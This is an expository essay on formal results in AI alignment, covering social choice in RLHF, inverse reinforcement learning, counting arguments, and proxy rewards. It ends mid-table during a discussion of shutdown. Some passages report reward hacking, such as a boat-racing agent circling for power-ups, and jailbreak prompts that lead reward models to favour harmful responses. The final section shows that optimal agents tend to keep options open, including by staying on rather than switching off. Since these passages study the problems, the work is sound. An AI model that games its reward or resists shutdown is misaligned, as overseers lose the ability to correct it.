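RLHF does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard preference learning ranks answers by *Borda count*, which here means the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each of the others. The classic Borda rule, which gives an option points according to its place in each voter's ranking, produces the same order.

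In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that a reward model that fits the data as well as possible ranks answers by their average actual win rate. Under such a model, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. All answers face the same opponents, and a higher score means a higher predicted win rate against each of them, so an answer with a higher score also has a higher actual average.

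Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though most raters prefer A to B. If developers had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first. The order of A and B therefore depends on C, which IIA forbids.

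This is not obviously a defect. The two raters who prefer B put A last, while the three who prefer A put B second, which suggests that the minority may feel more strongly. IIA requires the rule to ignore that evidence. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the general lesson of decades of work on Arrow's theorem is that IIA is the condition to weaken.

Weakening it creates problems, however. Raters can exploit the Borda count, as one would expect from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If two of the three raters who favour A pretend to rank B last, B's average falls to 50% and A wins. The result also depends on which answers developers include. Adding near-copies of C would increase B's lead, and language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but it requires someone to decide which answers count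 as similar.

The proof also assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes scores from features that answers share. This can also break unanimity. Halpern and colleagues prove that when a reward model adds up weighted features, the best-fitting model can score one answer higher even though every rater prefers the other. The theorem does not establish how common such cases are.

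Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens when the disagreement is between criteria instead of people. They trained a standard reward model on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. On pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, the model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness data. A different method, which estimates a range of scores for each response and uses one from the low end, reduced this to 13%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

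### Other ways around the theorem

The aggregation rules in Arrow's theorem use only rankings. If developers knew how much each person valued each answer, on a common scale, they could rank answers by average value without any cycles, and the order of A and B would not depend on C. For this reason, Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems. But a common scale requires someone to decide whether one person's 7 means the same as another's, and ratings encourage the exaggeration described above.

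Ordinary comparisons do not supply this information. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Suppose 80% of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States, while the other 20% need the information badly. Including it may have a high average value, but most comparisons go against it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Collecting more comparisons from each person would help. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong, opposing preferences, but two comparisons per person can, under mild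 conditions.

Another possibility is that people's preferences are less varied than Arrow's theorem allows. If answers range from brief to detailed, and everyone prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, majority voting between pairs never produces a cycle. The cost is that the method fails if people turn out to disagree in other ways. The evidence on this is mixed:

- In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, cycles were no more common than the 21% expected from random judgements on any of nine criteria.
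- *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, but only if preferences are random in a particular way. With three responses, about 6% of possible mixes of preferences are cyclic.
- *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures of a language model's performance, such as accuracy and speed, as the voters. It found at least one cycle among models in 51 of 57 subjects.

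Cycles are therefore a more serious worry when developers combine conflicting criteria than when they combine the judgements of people with similar training.

When a cycle does occur, no reward function can represent it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) works through the case of the three raters above, where each answer beats the next by two to one. To predict this, A's score would have to exceed B's by ln 2, B's exceed C's by ln 2, and C's exceed A's by ln 2. These differences add up to 3 ln 2, but score differences around a loop always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, so it predicts even odds in every comparison. Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed representation of the answers can make matters worse in one respect: it can reveal more cycles by separating answers that a cruder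 model would treat as identical.

A *lottery* avoids the need to rank the answers. The maximal lottery picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average in a majority comparison. For the three raters, it gives each answer a one-third chance. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards such a lottery. The drawback is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this may be fairer on a controversial question, but nobody would want it for a question about a safe dose of medicine.

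Lotteries can also remove the incentive to lie. One such method picks a rater at random and uses that person's favourite answer. But *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that with *k* raters, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total value. Developers may reasonably prefer a method that a determined rater could manipulate, especially if raters have little to gain from doing so.

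### Social choice as a design guide

Conitzer and colleagues treat all this as a guide for building systems. They argue that RLHF already combines people's preferences in a way that is hard to see, and that developers should choose the method deliberately. In one proposal, a jury ranks each set of answers and an explicit voting rule merges the rankings before the reward model is trained. In another, developers train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulate a vote among a representative sample each time a user asks a question. They also consider building several AI systems for groups that disagree strongly, which risks dividing people further or bringing the systems into conflict.

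These proposals leave open whose preferences should count. Developers can consult only a few people about a few questions, whereas Arrow's theorem concerns rules that take everyone's full ranking as input. Qiu (2024) studies this situation in *Representative Social Choice*. When every question has two possible answers, IIA imposes no constraint, because there is no third option to ignore. Suppose developers then choose, from all the policies a model could adopt, the one that agrees with the most sampled judgements. With enough samples, that policy is nearly the best available for the whole population. A more flexible model needs more samples, because it can more easily fit the quirks of the people sampled.

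With three or more outcomes per question, a version of Arrow's theorem holds again. Qiu first proves it on the assumption that every combination of collective rankings is possible, which is unrealistic for a trained network because its answers to different questions are linked. In a stronger version, Qiu allows such links and traces the impossibility to a cyclic structure in the set of rankings the system can produce. This makes the bridge premise more precise, since one could in principle check a model for that structure. Qiu gives reasons to expect language models to have some of the ingredients of this structure, but does not measure the cycles themselves.

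### How badly preference learning can misrepresent people

Breaking one of Arrow's conditions may matter a great deal or hardly at all, so recent work has tried to measure the loss. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value for users to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the value they could have had.

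They assume that each person values answers between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with a number *β* that measures how reliably choices follow values. When *β* is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the better one 99% of the time, but with a difference of 0.2 the figure is only 73%. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

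*β*/2 × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)),

which is about 2.5 when *β* is 5. NLHF achieves this bound. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high when *β* is large. If training also limits how far the chatbot can move from its earlier behaviour, as it normally does, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *β*, while NLHF keeps the same guarantee.

These are worst cases over all possible populations. An experiment in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) suggests that distortion may be much lower in real populations. The experiment used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and measured the results with other ratings. Even for the group it served worst, NLHF had an average distortion of 1.28, so that group got about 78% of the value of its own best single lottery. A new method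 that gives different lotteries to different groups reduced the figure to 1.08, or about 93%.

This method drops the assumption, shared by Arrow's theorem and Mishra's argument, that everyone must live with the same outcome. If half of users want one answer and half want another, any single lottery satisfies people half the time on average, but a chatbot with information about who wants which can satisfy everyone. The method requires information about which groups a user belongs to, and the old bound still applies if group membership is unrelated to the user's preferences. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also cannot settle questions that need a common answer, such as which dangerous requests a chatbot should refuse from anyone.

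### Arrhenius's theorems and uncertain objectives

Even if everybody agreed on how to combine preferences, it might be impossible to state a satisfactory goal for decisions that affect how many people will exist. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind in population ethics. Eckersley presents a simple one with four conditions, all of which hold "other things being equal":

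- **Quality:** some population in which everyone has an excellent life is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance Addition:** making everyone better off and adding extra people whose lives are worth living does not make things worse.
- **Inequality Aversion:** if a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it would be at least as good for everyone to be equal at a level slightly above the worst off.
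- **Egalitarian Dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then that one is better.

Suppose that a welfare of 100 is excellent, that 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living, and that P is the excellent population in the Quality condition:

| Population | People and welfare |
|---|---|
| P | 1 million at 100 |
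| Q | The same million at 101, and 100 million more at 1 |
| R | 101 million at 2 |
| S | 101 million at 3 |

Q is at least as good as P by Dominance Addition. R is at least as good as Q by Inequality Aversion, if 100 million is enough people (R also has slightly more total welfare). S is better than R by Egalitarian Dominance. So S is better than P, but Quality requires P to be at least as good as S. A system that maximises total welfare violates Quality, and one that maximises average welfare violates Dominance Addition.

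Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function that ranks every outcome. He proposes two ways for them to be uncertain about some comparisons. A system could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to compare. It must then leave at least two of the four comparisons open, because any three of them settle the fourth. It could instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of *n* steps, that minimum is 1/*n*.

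The mathematics is right, and it applies to learned goals as well as written ones, since a reward model that scores every outcome also ranks them all. But the recommendation does not follow from it. An uncertain system does not meet the four conditions either, since it leaves some of them unsettled or spreads the risk of violating them. One could instead reject a condition. Philosophers who accept that a vast population with poor lives could be better than P, for example, reject Quality. Eckersley replies that building any one answer into a system would be irresponsible while people disagree so much. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on moral disagreement and does not depend on Arrhenius's theorem.

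An uncertain system still has to act. If it assigns values to outcomes under each ranking and maximises the average, it has a utility function again. Eckersley suggests that it could ask for human supervision when no option is clearly best, or choose at random among options that are likely enough to be good. He admits that no way of handling incomparable options is ideal, and doing nothing can be the worst choice in a medical emergency.

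It is also unclear how many systems the theorem covers. A program that allocates hospital beds never has to compare P with S, and the four conditions may be consistent over the choices it faces. Eckersley answers that similar tensions already arise in decisions about medical spending, where officials trade length of life against its quality. Those tensions do arise, but each case needs its own demonstration that the decisions contain a full cycle.

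*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Eckersley's argument at length in a discussion of whether people can control AI. The theorem has little bearing on that question. It shows that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy four moral intuitions at once, and this would be true even if people could stop or correct every AI system whenever they liked.

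## No-free-lunch theorems and the inference of human values

Arrow's theorem assumes that each person's preferences are known. An AI system usually has to infer them from what people do, and there is a proof that behaviour alone can never determine them. The proof is one of the "no-free-lunch" theorems, which show that if every function is possible, nobody can learn the right one without further assumptions. The best-known of these theorems concerns ordinary machine learning.

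### Wolpert's theorem

*The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) compares learning methods by their errors on inputs missing from the training data. If every way of labelling the inputs is equally likely, all methods have the same expected error on those inputs. With two possible labels, that error is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Cross-validation is a standard procedure that tests several learning methods on held-back data and keeps the best. The theorem implies that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst, does just as well on Wolpert's average.

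Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the result with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds and none was tasty. The other two could be tasty or not in four ways, and the table shows how many of the two each predictor gets right:

| The truth about the two unseen kinds | Predicts "neither is tasty" | Predicts "both are tasty" | Predicts "only the second is tasty" |
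|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the second is tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first is tasty | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth possible prediction, "only the first is tasty", also averages one, because any guess about a bowl is right in exactly two of the four rows.

Taking the average means treating the four rows as equally likely. Six bad bowls then give no information about the seventh, and six thousand would give none either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that all learners do equally badly.

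Wolpert anticipated the objection. He accepted that some methods work better than others in practice, but argued that anyone who prefers a method must show that it is suited to the real world, since its rivals do better in other possible worlds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must also justify his own assumption that labellings come from a uniform distribution. He gives no good reason to think that they do, or that it makes sense to assign them probabilities at all.

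A weaker no-free-lunch result, which doesn't assume that all situations are equally likely, says that every method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some ways of extending the data over others. Many standard methods make this bias explicit by requiring the user to supply a model as well as data, and learning theory can show that these methods do well relative to that model.

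### Learning in a structured world

Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how closely real problems resemble random labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) addressed this question in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. But at most about two in a million strings can be shortened by 20 bits or more, so data drawn uniformly at random are almost always incompressible. No model of limited size can predict a large enough set of such data well.

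Goldblum and colleagues found that the labels in real data are not random. They used trained networks to compress the labels in image collections and tables of records, and the savings were far too large to be due to chance. They also converted tables into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well even though these images had no spatial structure, which suggests that quite different problems share a kind of simplicity.

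Neural networks also seem to favour simple patterns before training. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-2 models with random weights generated repetitive sequences far more often than uniform sampling would. They conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are "not directly" relevant to building models.

Wolpert's theorem gives no reason to doubt that AI systems can generalise. Van Rooij and colleagues made a similar mistake in their hardness argument when they treated human behaviour as an arbitrary distribution. The theorem does establish that training examples never determine by themselves what a network does on other inputs. A network biased towards simplicity will often predict well, but the simplest rule that fits the examples may not be the one its developers had in mind.

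### Planners and rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a person's preferences from their behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes its largest published application, in which Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery. The recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Such methods usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a method that allows for them needs a rule for which choices to count as mistakes.

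Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two components. The *reward function* R scores each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns those scores into behaviour, and includes the person's biases and lapses. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy π, the rule for what they do in each situation, so p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and wants to infer R.

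Suppose Ben takes cake instead of fruit at lunch every day. All of these pairs fit:

| How Ben chooses | What Ben values |
|---|---|
| He takes whatever he values most | Cake 1, fruit 0 |
| He takes whatever he values least | Cake 0, fruit 1 |
| He takes cake regardless of what he values | Anything |
| He takes what he values most, unless something sweet is in sight | Cake 0, fruit 1 |

A helpful assistant would serve cake if the first row is right and hide it if the last one is. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is general. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy.

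If an AI system acts on its guess about human values, the consequences could be severe. The *regret* of a policy is how far it falls short of the best policy for a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the system follows, its regret would be at least half of the greatest possible regret under some reward function it cannot rule out.

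Opposite values can fit the same behaviour even when nobody is irrational. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has two particular cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may be relying on the odds to win his money, or she may think his confidence means he has the cards and be calling to flatter him by letting him win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

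### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simple explanations rescues ordinary learning from Wolpert's theorem, so it is natural to try it here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, and argue as follows:

1. Applying a planner to a reward is a simple operation, so a short program turns any pair that fits into the person's policy. No such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
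2. A short program can also turn the policy into a pair. One such pair has a planner that just follows the policy and a reward that is always 0. Another has a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.
3. These pairs are therefore nearly as simple as any pair that fits.

Neither pair is useful, because the first implies that the person wants nothing, and the second implies that every action, including every mistake, is exactly what the person wanted.

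Simplicity also barely distinguishes what a person wants from what they most want to avoid. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the true planner-reward pair, and replace the planner with one that reverses the signs back before planning, the behaviour stays the same. The description is longer by at most the few bits needed for the two reversals.

Both arguments depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, since a contrived language could give the true pair a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which these basic operations are short. They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the true pair is much more complex than the useless ones, because it has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay for chocolate as opposed to wine.

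Explanations of "comparable complexity" can also differ widely in prior probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a gap of ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as likely as another. A particular language might therefore favour the true reward over its opposite by a wide margin. But the proof does not show which of the two it would favour, and further observation could not correct a bad choice, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

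### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that AI systems cannot learn human values. People face the same problem when they infer one another's values, yet they often agree about who wanted what and who made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and think a few might be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

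The theorem supports the claim that "AI cannot learn what people want" only if the AI system can rely on nothing but behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. RLHF already uses more, because the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters choose the option they value more at least half the time, which rules out a rater who always picks the answer they like least.

Asking people what they want does not by itself avoid the theorem, because speech is also behaviour, and a planner could produce false reports. Their answers help only if we assume something about when people are sincere and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss using the process behind a decision as evidence. If Alice were a program, one could read its code to see whether it computes the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But one would have to know what the program's variables stand for, and nobody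 can yet read a human brain this way.

Inferring human values still requires an assumption about human error that comes from outside the behavioural data, and that assumption can be wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, treats occasional lapses as noise but counts habitual ones as preferences. If Ben chooses cake over fruit on nine days out of ten, the formula gives cake a score about 2.2 points higher, even if he regrets it every time.

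### Which assumptions are enough

Later work has examined how much each assumption about behaviour narrows down the reward, and how much harm a wrong assumption does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the standard models of behaviour. Some ambiguity always remains, but it may be harmless. For example, doubling every reward does not change which action is best.

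In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very small errors in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a stronger reason for caution than the no-free-lunch result, because it applies to developers whose assumption about that link is nearly right.

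A known bias, however, can be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing a route near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whatever rewards lie beyond it, so an observer can't tell from their choice which reward they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward they value more. An observer who knows the person is an optimist therefore learns more about the person's preferences than if the person were rational.

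Developers can also try to control the errors. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a task from human demonstrations and then asks for more, telling the demonstrator which aspects of the task to focus on. It treats the new demonstrations as reliable about those aspects and less reliable about the others. The instruction supplies the missing assumption about error if people follow it.

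*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an AI system can tell a biased user from an unbiased one. The user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and tends to return to those that seem to do well. Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time and the biased user mistakes half of its failures for successes. That user sees a success rate of 70%, and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. The paper proves that an observer that sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user it is watching.

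Intervention can help an observer detect confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures more heavily the more they trust an option. If the observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user eventually abandons it, while a user with a strong enough confirmation bias keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues calculate how many failures are enough to distinguish the two users at any desired error rate.

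This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, including rigged ones. The test works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two kinds of user, both of whom choose by the same known rule and start with the same beliefs. The observer needs these assumptions to interpret the evidence from the intervention. Deliberately making things go wrong for users would also be unacceptable in many real settings.

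### The claim that safe policies have measure zero

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about every reward function that fits a person's behaviour. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, considers every policy an AI system could have, and argues that so few are safe that training will never find one. A set has *measure zero* if it takes up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper takes up no area. A dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting the line. Yao claims that the safe settings of a network's weights form such a set, and compares finding one to hitting "an infinitely thin target".

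Yao calls a policy *ε-robustly safe* if no input leads to a catastrophic output, even after a change to the input smaller than ε. The proof is for ReLU networks and uses a *safety margin*, the shortest distance from any input to the boundary where the network's decision changes. A network counts as robustly safe if its margin is at least ε. The argument then goes:

1. Suppose the safe settings do take up some volume. Then there is a safe setting *w* around which nearly all settings are safe, if one looks closely enough.
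2. The margin changes continuously with the weights, and some small change to *w* reduces it.
3. The margin can therefore be pushed below ε, so there are unsafe settings arbitrarily close to *w*, which contradicts step 1.

Step 3 fails if the margin at *w* is greater than ε. The margin changes continuously, so it stays above ε when the change to the weights is small enough. All the settings in some region around *w* are therefore safe. This region has positive volume, which is the opposite of what Yao set out to prove.

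The conclusion would not follow even if there were unsafe settings arbitrarily close to every safe one, because the unsafe settings could still make up a negligible share of the total. Fractions, for example, occur in every interval of the number line but take up none of its length.

A network with a single weight *w* that outputs ReLU(*wx*) for inputs *x* between 0 and 1 is a counterexample to the theorem. If any output above 1 counts as catastrophic, every weight up to 1 is safe. If the network also has to be safe for inputs up to 1.1, every weight up to about 0.9 is still safe.

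Yao's own simulation also conflicts with the claim that acceptable policies have measure zero. Of 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies, about 186 (0.372%) had a probability of causing harm below the chosen limit of 1%. Yao presents this as support for the theorem, but the expected number would be zero if the claim were true. Another theorem is supposed to extend the result from perfect safety to any small error rate, but its proof treats the policies that meet a loose limit as a subset of those that meet a strict one, when the reverse is true.

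Other parts of the paper assume most of what they conclude. One theorem states that training almost never reaches a safe policy, but its axioms already say that the safe set is extremely thin and that training paths avoid thin sets. Another calculates the share of safe policies by assuming that exactly one function is safe. The eight kinds of oatmeal can be labelled in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so under that assumption the share is 1 in 256. If safety only required never answering "tasty" for two poisonous kinds, 64 of the 256 labellings would be safe.

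Yao also argues, without mathematics, that developers face an "Enumeration Paradox": they use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, yet they would need that list to teach safety with examples covering every rule. This overlooks generalisation. A learner with a suitable bias can get unlisted cases right, which is why machine learning is useful. Whether it gets the dangerous cases right is uncertain, and Yao fairly points out that a system would have to see about a million ordinary situations to meet a one-in-a-million disaster. Developers can write or simulate examples of rare disasters, though they may fail to think of the ones that matter.

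### What training finds

If safe policies had measure zero, weights picked at random would have zero probability of producing one, but training does not pick weights at random. For example, a training method that minimises (*w* − 3)² by halving the distance to 3 at each step, starting one unit away, is within a millionth of 3 after 20 steps, even though the single point 3 has measure zero. Like the hardness argument, this counting argument would rule out networks that label photographs, since nearly all possible labellings are wrong. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares such reasoning to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare among possible ones to have evolved.

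The share of safe policies also depends on how one counts them. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random.

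For neural networks, counting functions and counting weights can give very different results. Yao counts both, but the experiments with untrained GPT-2 models suggest that random weights produce simple functions much more often than a count of functions would imply. Training then changes the distribution of functions again.

One commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of almost any space of possible goals unless somebody put very specific information into the process. The post's author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce something without legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The commenter is right that friendly goals need an explanation, and the author accepted that counting provides some evidence. But training does put in a great deal of specific information, through the data and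 the reward. Whether it is enough to produce the goals developers want depends on how training works. A preference for simple functions does not guarantee those goals, since a simple goal can also be harmful.

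## Theorems about optimal agents: proxy rewards, power-seeking and shutdown

Developers who train an agent with rewards usually have to reward a measurable *proxy* for what they want. In one boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for collecting power-ups learned to steer in circles collecting them instead of following the track. Researchers have proved theorems about when proxy rewards can mislead, whether agents that maximise rewards will seek power, and whether they will resist shutdown. The theorems concern idealised agents, which can adopt any policy, always find the best one, or have perfectly consistent preferences. Applying them to trained systems requires the bridge premise that those systems resemble the idealised agents.

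### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Let *J*₁(π) and *J*₂(π) be the total rewards that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

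If there are no such policies, improving the proxy can never reduce the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen:

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy value | Hackable? | Example of a wrong ranking by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
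| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

These answers assume that the robot either always cleans a room or never does. If it can also choose at random, the first pair becomes hackable. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic on half of all days. Its proxy reward is 0.5 and its true reward is 1.5. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic every day, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

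Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can use any policy, including those that involve chance, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof represents each policy as a point in space whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward function rises steadily in one direction. For the robot, the true reward rises in the direction (1, 1, 1) and the proxy in the direction (1, 1, 0). Unless the two directions are the same, some step raises one reward and lowers the other, such as doing more of the attic and less of the kitchen. If the available policies fill a region with room to move in every direction, a small enough step of this kind leads from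 one available policy to another.

The region can be very small. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that score within a fixed margin of the best possible, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action.

### Finite sets of policies

With only finitely many policies, the misleading step may not lead from any one of them to another. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists in this case. They gradually rotate the true reward's direction towards a direction that ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order. Just before the order reverses, the two policies tie, and the reward function at that point is the proxy.

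*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem by adding the condition that the points for the policies must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward function can only rise, fall or stay level, so it must rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, rank them in reverse, or rank them all equally.

A trained network has finite precision, so it can have only finitely many policies. This doesn't help developers much, because there are so many possible settings of the weights, and many of the resulting policies are so similar, that a proxy noticeably different from the true reward will very probably rank some pair of them in the wrong order.

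The definition of hackability weakens the argument more than the idealised set of policies does. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, however small the loss of true reward and however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in theory solve climate change and get a low score for it, but it is very unlikely to discover that policy. Skalse and colleagues give this example and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", yet they conclude that learned reward functions are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim that these functions are hackable, but whether they can be safely optimized depends on how far the true reward falls during training.

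Recent language models provide examples of misranked pairs. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison of how often models guess, o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy but gave far more wrong answers, so a developer who wanted a reliable model would prefer GPT-5-mini. The comparison shows that accuracy, a common proxy, is hackable in practice, but it does not show how often training pushes a model in the wrong direction.

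### Staying close to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of unhackability "clearly too restrictive". It proposes that a definition of reward hacking should apply only to proxies that were reasonable to begin with and set a threshold below which the true reward counts as too low.

A short calculation shows why a reasonable proxy can be safe to improve a little but not a lot. Take a chatbot whose current behaviour is the *reference policy*, and call the difference between an answer's proxy score and its true score the error. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error over the reference policy's answers. To measure how far a new policy has moved, divide each answer's new probability by its old one, subtract 1, square the result, and let *D* be the average over the reference policy's answers. Then

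gain in true score ≥ gain in proxy score − σ√*D*.

Suppose that proxy scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that σ is 0.5. The new policy picks at random from the reference policy's best-scoring answers:

| Answers the new policy picks from | Gain in proxy score | √*D* | Guaranteed gain in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
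| Best 1% | 2.67 | 9.9 | None (the bound is −2.3) |

In the last row, this argument no longer rules out a fall in the true score, but it does not show that the score will fall. Agents that choose this way are called *quantilizers*, and Skalse and colleagues list them among the possible alternatives to full optimisation. RLHF's penalty for moving too far from earlier behaviour does not automatically provide this guarantee, because it usually uses a different measure of distance, which can be small even when *D* is large.

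### Why most reward functions favour staying on

Some of an agent's behavior might be predictable even if its reward function is unknown. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied optimal policies, which earn the highest possible total reward. They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

A simplified version of their example has an agent that can either switch itself off for good or enter a room. In the room, it can stay by the window or by the door for as long as it likes. If the agent cares about its average reward in the long run, it will go wherever the reward is highest and stay there. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3:

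| Off | Window | Door | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
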